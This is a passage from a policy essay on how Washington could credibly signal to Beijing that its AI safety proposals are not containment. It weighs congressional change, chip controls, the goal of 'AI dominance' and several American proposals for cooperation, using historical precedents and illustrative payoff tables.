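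Congress changes more often. The Democrats won control on 3 November 2026, and the new members take their seats in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, so the sponsors of the current AI bills will have to reintroduce them. The new Congress may be more willing to limit American developers, since Democrats lead all three serious proposals. But according to AsiaOne, both parties are pressing for a tougher line on China, so Beijing may see the same Congress restrain American companies while also restricting Chinese ones.

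Trump's successor would also do most of the work of carrying out a new law. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in January 2027 with its 18-month delay, most of it would take effect about six months before Trump left office, so Beijing would have to judge how a president not yet elected would carry it out.

North Korea had a similar problem in 1994. In October the Clinton administration promised it fuel oil and two nuclear power reactors in return for a freeze on its plutonium programme. Less than three weeks later, Republicans who disliked the deal won both houses of Congress. Congress was reluctant to pay for the oil, deliveries often came late, and the reactors fell years behind schedule. North Korea kept to the freeze but secretly worked on enriching uranium, and the agreement collapsed in 2002 under George W. Bush. North Korea might have cheated anyway, but the delays gave it a reason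 to pursue a second route to a bomb.

A signal can fail even if the rival fully believes the sender, because the rival may doubt that the commitment will last. Suppose that by joining an AI agreement China would lose 10 units of value immediately and gain 4 a year for five years, but would receive each year's gain only if Washington had kept its part until then.

| Chance that Washington keeps its part in any one year | China's expected benefit | Expected result after the cost of 10 |
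|---|---|---|
| 90% | 14.7 | +4.7 |
| 78% | 10.1 | About zero |
| 70% | 7.8 | −2.2 |

At 70 per cent, China stays out even if it thinks the present government is completely sincere. A costlier signal of good intent would not help, because Beijing doubts the next government's intentions.

### Suspicion as a bargaining position

Beijing has its own motives for saying it is unconvinced. Roytburg lists looser chip controls among Xi's main requests for the September summit. If Chinese leaders privately decided that an American safety proposal was sincere, saying so would weaken their case for getting something in return. Complaints about containment also help justify the money China spends on its own chips and appeal to developing countries that Beijing wants in its new AI organisation.

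Like an American denial, a complaint from Beijing is therefore weak evidence of what the government thinks. Beijing might complain just as loudly if it were not suspicious. Its friendliness is no more reliable. Within three days in November, it accused Washington of coercion and gave the American president an unusually warm welcome, and both served its interest in stopping further controls.

Washington could also make the opposite mistake and dismiss real fear as propaganda. In the early 1980s Soviet leaders said publicly that the United States was preparing for nuclear war, and in 1984 American intelligence analysts judged that this was largely propaganda. But the KGB had also secretly ordered its officers abroad to look for signs of an attack, such as lights left on at night in defence ministries, and Moscow had no propaganda reason to do that in secret. A 1990 review for the White House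 concluded that at least some of the fear had probably been genuine, though historians still disagree about how close it came to causing a war.

### What Beijing does in private

The KGB's orders were better evidence than Soviet speeches because they took up officers' time and nobody expected Americans to see them. American officials can judge China's conduct on AI the same way, by looking for actions that would waste money or embarrass Beijing if it did not mean them.

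| What Beijing does | What would suggest that it believed an American signal | Why it might do the same anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | It stops paying a premium to replace American technology that it can still buy | Chinese replacements have become good enough |
| Regulation | It puts a matching limit on its own developers | It fears AI, or wants more control over the companies |
| Delegations | It sends engineers and regulators who can discuss models in detail | It wants to learn about American technology |

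So far the evidence on spending, such as the rationing of H200 chips, points weakly to distrust. Regulation offers more encouraging evidence on whether Beijing thinks the danger is real. Chinese rules require developers to report some incidents, and an official framework from September 2025 lists loss of human control among the risks of AI. Beijing would have little reason to put this in guidance for its own companies if it thought Americans had invented the danger, though it could still think they are exploiting fear of it.

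Delegations are the easiest to observe. In Geneva in 2024, China sent diplomats to meet American technical experts, which suggests it expected a political argument. In 2026 it sent He Lifeng, who also handles trade with the United States. That may mean Beijing sees AI as one more item to bargain over, or only that it was matching Washington's choice of Bessent. If the Americans sent engineers to the next round and China still sent trade officials, matching would no longer explain China's choice.

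Beijing made threats over the November rule but still extended its waiver on critical minerals, so it evidently thought the trade truce was worth keeping.

### Remedies and their limits

The simplest way to make a promise last is to pass a statute instead of signing an executive order. But a president may decline to enforce a statute, as Beijing knows from TikTok. In 2024 large majorities in both parties voted to ban the app unless its Chinese owner sold the American business. After the deadline passed in January 2025, Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce the law, and he kept renewing that instruction for about a year while he arranged a sale. He could suspend a limit on American AI developers in the same way. Congress could guard against this by letting state attorneys general enforce the limit too.

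A law also lasts longer if both parties have a stake in it. In 1991 Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican, persuaded the Senate to spend American money on securing and dismantling Soviet weapons. The programme in Russia continued under four presidents, until 2012, when Moscow declined to renew the agreement behind it. In 2026, however, the two parties agree most easily on being tough on China. The sponsors of a limit on American developers might have to add new chip controls to win Republican votes, and those controls would restore the lead that the limit was supposed to give up.

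A single negotiator could at least stop one department from offering what another has not approved. Washington very nearly has one in Bessent, but Beijing still received contradictory messages because he was carrying out a policy that combined talks with restrictions. Giving the AI talks to someone else would keep them further from the chip dispute, but that person would be less able to say what Washington would do next. The negotiator needs the president's approval before making a public offer, and Bessent seems to have lacked it in September.

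The United States could easily warn Beijing before taking unwelcome measures. Under a 1988 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union told each other at least 24 hours before test-launching a long-range missile. The tests went ahead, but neither side had to wonder whether a launch was an attack. China gave the Pentagon some notice before it fired a long-range missile into the Pacific in September 2024. Bessent could similarly have called He a day before the November rule, explained what it covered, and confirmed that the AI talks would continue.

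A day's notice is too short for Chinese companies to move many chips, but a leak could still upset markets, and critics in Congress would say that Trump was asking permission. Holding the rule back until after the summit would have been worse, because Xi would have welcomed Trump at the airport and learned a week later that Trump had kept the rule from him.

Small, repeated steps need the least trust to begin. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) write in the title of their commentary, *Before the first AI crisis*, that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking". George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, told Ng that the two governments might start with something relatively easy, such as farm trade, to build trust. If they exchanged one AI warning or test message a month from January 2027, they would have exchanged about two dozen by the time the next US president took office, and officials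 in both capitals would be used to the routine.

A government pursuing containment could also send two dozen messages, so the routine would not build enough trust to support a limit on training. The messages would be most informative during a quarrel. If Washington reported an embarrassing accident in the week that China cut off exports of a mineral, or Beijing answered a warning in the week of a new chip rule, the other side would learn that the sender valued the channel for its own sake.

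## Which signals fit the American goal of AI dominance

Even a president with a disciplined cabinet and a helpful Congress might refuse to send many of these signals, because official American policy is to dominate AI. Trump adopted that policy on 23 January 2025, three days after returning to office, in an order that commits the United States to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security (Federal Register, 2025). The order defines artificial intelligence but not dominance, and it never mentions China.

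### The policy on paper, 2025–2026

The January order gave officials 180 days to write a plan. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published that July, says the United States must have the world's most powerful AI systems and get other countries to adopt American models, hardware and standards. Trump went further in the preamble, which the Harvard Kennedy School quotes, and called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

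The plan also backed research that people worried about AI risk have long wanted, proposing a programme led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on understanding how models work and keeping them under control. The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), justifies this partly on military grounds, because the armed forces cannot easily use systems whose behaviour nobody can predict. A government might therefore fund this research to build better weapons, so Beijing can learn little from the spending about whether AI risk proposals are containment.

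In December 2025 Trump issued an order on state AI laws, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Its aim is dominance "through a minimally burdensome national policy framework". According to the order, American companies are in a race with adversaries for supremacy and can win only if they are free of cumbersome regulation. The order set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws the Commerce Department considers onerous. But it also told federal regulators to consider a national standard for reporting and disclosure. The White House sent out proposals for a single national standard in March 2026, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026).

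By June 2026 the administration had begun to worry about what the newest models could do. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order that created the voluntary testing scheme, Trump credited the American lead partly to his refusal to regulate AI heavily, but acknowledged that advanced models raise new security problems. PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reports that he had postponed a similar order less than two weeks earlier because he feared it could weaken America's technological lead.

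The delay weakened the order. The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model, and the final order cut that to 30, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The White House denied that it was overseeing models at all and called that level of intervention "government overreach", according to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department cut off foreign access to Anthropic's best models. The administration evidently minds intervention less when it can decide case by case and the restriction falls on foreigners.

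### Four meanings of dominance

These documents use one word for at least four aims.

- The most capable models. American developers should build the most powerful AI systems.
- The largest share of world markets. Breaking Defense quotes the Action Plan's prediction that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set global AI standards". The plan proposes to sell foreign buyers complete packages of chips, models and software, which the law firm Davis Polk (2025) describes as a way to displace rival countries' products.
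- Military superiority. The armed forces must adopt AI aggressively to keep their "global military preeminence", in a passage quoted by DefenseScoop (2025).
- Freedom from outside rules. States, foreign governments and international bodies should not burden American developers, although a light national standard is acceptable. Washington would still like to influence everyone else's rules. The Action Plan aims to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies, according to GovCIO's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*, and MacCarthy and Schonander mention an idea floated at a G7 meeting in 2026 for an American-led coalition to shape AI rules.

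The aims of AI dominance can conflict, since Nvidia's sales to China increase the American share of the chip market but help Chinese developers catch up. Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, argue that Washington cannot claim to want to win the AI race while it protects loopholes for China. Supporters of the sales hoped to keep China dependent on American technology, but Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* found this hope hard to reconcile with Beijing's drive for self-reliance. Bauerle Danzman (2026), in *A Strategy of Extraction*, thinks deal-making has been replacing strategy altogether. She recalls that Trump first demanded 20 per cent of the revenue from the 2025 chip sales and settled for 15 per cent after negotiating with Jensen Huang.

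Full containment would also conflict with the market aim. McFaul (2026) estimates in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China* that a sharp break with the Chinese economy would cost over $1 trillion in lost American sales over ten years.

Having the most capable models can mean being first by a safe margin or being as far ahead as possible. BIS took the first view when it allowed the H200 sales, since it wanted to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding America's. Sullivan took the second in 2022 when he asked for as large a lead as possible, and so did Trump when he used the word "unchallenged". A government that only wants to be first can let China improve, but one that wants the largest possible lead has a reason to hold China back. Beijing could not easily distinguish that policy from containment.

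### The signals set against the four meanings

In the table, a signal is "compatible" if Washington could send it and lose little of that kind of dominance, "strained" if Washington would lose a noticeable part, and "contradictory" if Washington could not send it and still pursue the aim as the documents state it.

| Signal | Most capable models | Largest market share | Military superiority | Freedom from outside rules |
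|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal law on testing and incident reports | Compatible | Compatible | Compatible | Strained |
| Two-year law with a 60–90-day waiting period for American developers | Strained | Compatible | Strained | Contradictory |
| Ceiling on capability, shared with China | Contradictory | Strained | Strained | Contradictory |
| Leaving safety out of the case for chip controls | Compatible | Compatible | Compatible | Compatible |
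| Selling China recent AI chips | Strained | Compatible | Strained | Compatible |
| Selling China machines for making advanced chips | Contradictory | Contradictory | Contradictory | Compatible |
| Exempting companies outside AI and weapons from the Affiliates Rule | Compatible | Compatible | Compatible | Compatible |
| Joint test of agent hijacking | Compatible | Compatible | Compatible | Compatible |
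| Showing Chinese scientists the records of American AI accidents | Compatible | Strained | Compatible | Compatible |
| Channel for AI incidents | Compatible | Compatible | Compatible | Compatible |
| War-powers law that covers attacks by AI | Compatible | Compatible | Strained | Compatible |
| Asking allies to pass laws that would punish a broken American promise | Compatible | Strained | Compatible | Contradictory |

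The waiting period is the hardest row to mark. It would use up between a sixth and a third of the American lead, so the United States would still have the best models. That could fit the goal of dominance if dominance means only being first, but it would contradict the goal if dominance means having the largest possible lead. The wait would do less harm to market share, because a company could presumably sell a new model while waiting to use it for research.

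It is also debatable whether a law passed by Congress counts as an outside rule. But this administration thought 90 days of voluntary review was too long and cut it to 30, so it could hardly describe a compulsory wait of at least 60 days as minimally burdensome. A law on testing and incident reports would be much easier for it to accept, particularly if the law replaced the state laws, because the December order already raises the possibility of a national standard for disclosure.

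Most seriously proposed safety rules would barely affect the AI race. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in compute and estimates that concrete safety demands would reduce it by perhaps 1 or 2 per cent, at most from 10 to 9.8. That is a good argument for adopting the rules, but it also means that a government pursuing containment could adopt them with little sacrifice, so they would be a weak signal that it is not.

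Selling recent chips to China would raise Nvidia's market share but might lower that of American model developers, who compete abroad with the models that Chinese companies train. The table lists the sales as compatible because the revenue is immediate ($2.4 billion in one quarter of 2026) and the loss of customers is hypothetical, though Anthropic would probably rate the sales differently.

A war-powers law would leave all American weapons in place but limit how quickly a president could use them without Congress. The limit would have little effect on the country's ability to defend itself, but would make it considerably harder to threaten an attack.

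Four of the signals are compatible with the goal of AI dominance: the change in how officials justify chip controls, the Affiliates Rule exemption, the hijacking test and the incident channel. Washington could send all four within a month. A government patiently pursuing containment could also send them and still keep its chip controls and its lead.

### Four American proposals

Several American writers have proposed ways to work with China on AI safety despite the two countries' rivalry. They disagree about whether Beijing needs reassurance and, if so, how much.

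McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, thinks China will not negotiate seriously while it believes it can catch up. To change that, he thinks Washington could loosen its controls and trust China to behave well, wait for an AI disaster frightening enough to change Beijing's mind, or apply "maximum pressure" through export controls. He considers only the last option responsible. In the spring of 2026 he put the American lead at eight months and thought that closing loopholes in the export controls could extend it to 18 or 24 months, because he expected China to produce only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power as American firms that year.

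He expects that a China that was far behind and afraid of American AI would see an advantage in a treaty that put even modest limits on American models. He also thinks it would be more likely to obey the treaty, because it would fear that the United States could use its better models to detect cheating and retaliate. Until China is in that position, he wants talks on safety alone. His plan relies on fear to make China comply, so he is not trying to persuade Beijing that American proposals are not containment.

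McGuire's main precedent is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, after which the superpowers took only nine months to agree on a hotline and a partial test ban. But the United States was then far ahead in nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union also responded to the crisis by building more missiles. The two governments did not agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. So the precedent supports him on hotlines, but it is much less clear that a frightened rival will accept a limit that keeps it behind.

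Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, asks for less. He doubts that binding agreements are possible now and thinks trust between the two governments is unrealistic and unnecessary. In his approach, the "AI safety in parallel" that MacCarthy and Schonander took up, each country acts for its own security. Talks help each side do this better and judge how well the other understands the problem. An American cannot rely on a Chinese official's assurance that his government takes a risk "very seriously", but Sheehan thinks a detailed conversation often reveals whether anyone has worked on it.

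He would share techniques that improve safety much more than ability. If a method made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable, he would probably want even an adversary to have it. The Carnegie Endowment, where he works, has suggested that neither side should share specialist knowledge about fields such as biology, or explain how it prompts models to disclose sensitive data. He would walk away if Chinese officials only wanted to exchange safety measures for chips, because he thinks a government that adopts safety measures as a concession will carry them out badly.

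This approach fits every meaning of dominance, and it needs no costly signal because neither side gives anything up for the other. The Center for American Progress also thinks the talks require mutual self-interest rather than mutual trust. But self-interest works best for dangers that a country can reduce alone, such as a model that helps criminals within its borders. If each government would like to slow down but fears that the other will not, both have a self-interested reason to keep going. Sheehan thinks better information would help somewhat, because leaders who know nothing about the other side's safety work will assume the worst. He also admits that his approach may not be enough, depending on how the technology develops.

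Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, and Peter Salib, a law professor, have opposed the race for longer. In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025), they argued that the rational American response to China's progress was to collaborate. A month later, in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025), they proposed that the two governments jointly back the world's best AI laboratory.

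In their later, tougher plan, *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will not agree to slow down if the agreement leaves it permanently in second place. They would have Washington threaten to throttle China's chip supply to bring about a deal that limits both countries. Like McGuire, they believe in pressure, but they want to use it to get an agreement China could accept, while he first wants to make the American lead as large as possible.

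In *America First Meets Safety First* (2025), Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy adviser, and Grace Werner are more hopeful about Trump himself. They describe his first term as a time of deals based on shared interests rather than shared values, and think an AI agreement could suit a president who wants to be remembered as a peacemaker. They suggest that Washington has one less quarrel with Beijing if it no longer puts the liberal international order first. They also note that Trump has spoken of AI as "the rabbit that gets away", which suggests he has thought about losing control of it.

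Brundage and Werner want the United States to keep competing, but they believe export controls can only delay powerful Chinese AI, because China has plenty of skilled engineers and will eventually get more computing power. They consider it most urgent to reassure Chinese leaders that American AI doesn't threaten the Communist Party's hold on power. If Chinese leaders thought it did, they might hurry an invasion of Taiwan, attack the chip supply chain or merge their AI companies into a single national champion. Brundage and Werner suggest that Washington could also spend money on things that benefit everyone, such as repairing open-source software on a large scale.

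The evidence since they wrote in April 2025 is mixed. Trump has made several deals with Xi, including the incident channel, but none of them limits AI. Shortly before the September 2026 summit, Forlini (2026), in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, reported that both presidents seemed uninterested in slowing down. Trump's taste for deals makes an agreement possible if he decides he wants one. It also gives Beijing a reason to hold out for access to chips, which he has sold before.

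### Chinese objections to cooperating under pressure

Many of these writers treat Cold War arms control as a success to copy, but some influential people in China see it as a warning. According to McGuire, leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and they believe that Soviet concessions to the United States contributed to the Soviet Union's decline.

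*Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, a May 2026 opinion column in Townhall, describes an exchange in Beijing. The columnist told a counterpart there that the superpowers took more than a decade after the Cuban missile crisis to build up nuclear coordination, and the counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

Both accounts come from Americans, and military strategists in most countries are wary of arms control. But the objection is hard to dismiss, because Gorbachev did make large concessions shortly before the Soviet Union broke up. Historians mostly blame the breakup on the economy and the rise of nationalism in the republics. A Chinese official who rejects the strategists' explanation could still notice that the Soviet government, which did more than any other to reassure its rival, no longer exists.

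Other Chinese critics object to asking for China's help while trying to slow it down. Xiang Ligang, the commentator who thought Amodei contradicted himself by doing both, could say the same of McGuire. McGuire writes that at the Geneva talks in 2024, Chinese diplomats responded to American experts on shared risks by complaining about chip controls. He takes this as proof that Beijing sees safety talks as a way to get technology. It could equally show that the diplomats did not see the risks and the controls as separate subjects, since one White House official had both helped shape the controls and led the American delegation.

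### Where the proposals part

These writers all want to reduce the risks from AI without the United States falling behind, but they disagree on narrower questions.

| | Does the American lead have to last? | Does safety depend on a lead? | Can pressure and reassurance go together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire | Yes, until China stops hoping to catch up | Yes, because fear of American AI makes China comply | Pressure comes first, and talks exclude chips |
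| Sheehan | He leaves this open | No, because each country gains from its own safety work | Talks exclude chips and require little reassurance |
| Goldstein and Salib | No, because China would reject permanent second place | Only in that control of chips gives Washington something to threaten | Yes, through a threat joined to a mutual deal |
| Brundage and Werner | The United States can stay ahead but cannot keep advanced AI to itself | No, and a push for supremacy could make China reckless | Yes, by competing while reassuring the Communist Party about its survival |

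McGuire's own numbers complicate his argument that safety depends on a lead. If China makes only 2 per cent as much AI computing power as American firms, the United States probably already has enough of a lead to be careful. *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* (Vagle, 2026) argues that people who expect China to win if America paces itself misjudge what Beijing can do. It compares this fear to the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a large Soviet lead in missiles that turned out not to exist. McGuire could answer that Chinese companies also rent and smuggle American chips, and that China is only eight months behind despite its small production. That small gap is the best evidence on his side, but it also suggests that a shortage of Chinese-made chips matters less than he thinks.

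The sharpest disagreement is over chips. McGuire and Sheehan would both keep them out of the safety talks, while Goldstein and Salib would build the deal around them. A threat works only if the other side can escape the punishment by complying. Suppose that a deal to slow down would cost China 6, and that losing its supply of American chips would cost it 10. If China expects to lose the chips only by refusing, it accepts. Now suppose it sees a probability *q* that Washington will cut off the chips anyway, after China has agreed. It should then accept only if:

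6 + 10*q* < 10

China therefore accepts only if it estimates that *q* is below 40 per cent. So even a coercive deal needs some reassurance. The history of reversed chip decisions makes the threat believable, but it also makes the promise to stop less believable.

Washington can also use up its threat to withhold chips. If existing controls leave China with American chips worth only 5 to it, China would rather lose them than accept a deal that leaves it 6 worse off, even if it trusts Washington completely. The United States would then have to offer to restore some supplies. The November 2026 rule on remote access moved policy closer to using up the threat, and McGuire's maximum pressure would go further. He would accept this because he expects fear of American models to make China negotiate. Goldstein and Salib's plan needs the chips for that purpose, so Washington cannot easily follow both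 plans.

### When a signal costs dominance nothing

Unlike the risk-only government in the earlier examples, a government that openly seeks dominance will be most comfortable sending signals that leave its dominance intact. A government pursuing containment would usually be comfortable sending those signals too, so if Beijing sees no others, it has little reason to stop viewing the risk proposals as containment.

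A costly signal can be compatible with the goal of American dominance if dominance and containment differ. Beijing already knows that Trump wants America to win, but it does not know whether he would be satisfied with first place or wants China as far behind as possible. A signal can therefore be useful if it narrows the gap while keeping America ahead.

Suppose the two-year law with the waiting period would cut the American lead from nine months to seven. On an illustrative scale, either kind of government would value Beijing's trust at 10 and put the harm from slower growth and angry companies at 4. A government content with first place would put the harm from losing two months of its lead at 2, while a government trying to contain China would put it at 8.

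| | Content with first place | Containing government |
|---|---|---|
| Value of Beijing's trust | 10 | 10 |
| Cost in growth and politics | 4 | 4 |
| Cost of a lead two months shorter | 2 | 8 |
| Net result of adopting the limit | +4 | −2 |

The government that wants first place would adopt the limit, so Beijing could tell the two governments apart. But this requires a comfortable American lead. If American developers were only three months ahead and the limit would cut that to one, a government content with first place might fear losing it and rate the harm from the limit at 8 as well. It would then refuse the limit, and Beijing could not tell its refusal from hostility.

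McGuire's larger lead would not solve this. Letting a 24-month lead fall to 22 months would not alarm Washington, but a government pursuing containment could also give up two months with little loss, so the concession would be weak evidence against containment. Washington would also have gained the larger lead by tightening the controls that made Beijing suspicious.

A government could also give up some of one kind of dominance to keep another. This signal is credible only if a government pursuing containment would be reluctant to give up the same thing.

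Accepting some outside rules on AI developers would be the easiest concession. Congress could require tests and incident reports, and American developers would still have the best models, the most customers and the Pentagon's business. But such rules do not help China, so a government trying to contain China would lose no more by adopting them than any other government would. They would show Beijing little except that Washington takes AI accidents seriously. Giving up some military freedom, through a war-powers law or an end to secrecy for AI weapons, would reassure Beijing more about coercion than about containment.

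Conceding some market share is a more promising signal. Washington could promise not to press other countries to reject any Chinese model that passed the same safety tests as American models. American companies would keep their technical lead but lose some foreign customers. A government trying to contain China would dislike this more than one that only wanted to stay ahead, because foreign customers help pay for the next Chinese model and help China set standards. A government worried about AI risk would have a reason to like the promise, because it would reward Chinese developers for passing the tests. Beijing could check fairly easily whether Washington had kept its promise, because the other countries would know whether American diplomats had pressured them.

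The drawback is that Washington may be giving up little, because Chinese open-weight models are cheap and may win those customers whatever American diplomats say. The promise would also leave the chip controls in place, so Chinese companies would be freer to sell their models but still could not train them on the best chips. And it would conflict with the Action Plan's export packages, which are partly meant to take these customers from China.

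The H200 sales, by contrast, gave up a little of the American technical lead for revenue and market share. Because Washington profited from the sales, Beijing had no reason to see them as restraint.

The last way to avoid Goldstein and Salib's objection is to make the American lead temporary. Their objection concerns a deal that keeps China second for good, and a president might care most about being first while he is in office. Suppose Chinese models are nine months behind, and in January 2027 the two governments agree to a common ceiling at the level American developers would reach in July 2028 at their present pace. Chinese developers, at the same pace, would reach it nine months later, in April 2029. The United States would have the best models until then, and Trump's term ends in January 2029. He could truthfully say that America had led throughout his presidency, and Xi could say that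 China had not accepted second place.

The table marks a shared ceiling as contradictory because the documents refer to sustaining dominance, and this version gives that dominance an end date. A containing government would be likely to refuse the ceiling for the same reason. The practical difficulties are large, though. There is no agreed way to measure capability precisely enough to set the ceiling, and if AI keeps speeding up, developers could reach it in months instead of years. A ceiling that high might also allow models too dangerous to build. In the summer of 2028, during a presidential election campaign, American developers would reach the ceiling and have to stop while their Chinese competitors caught up.
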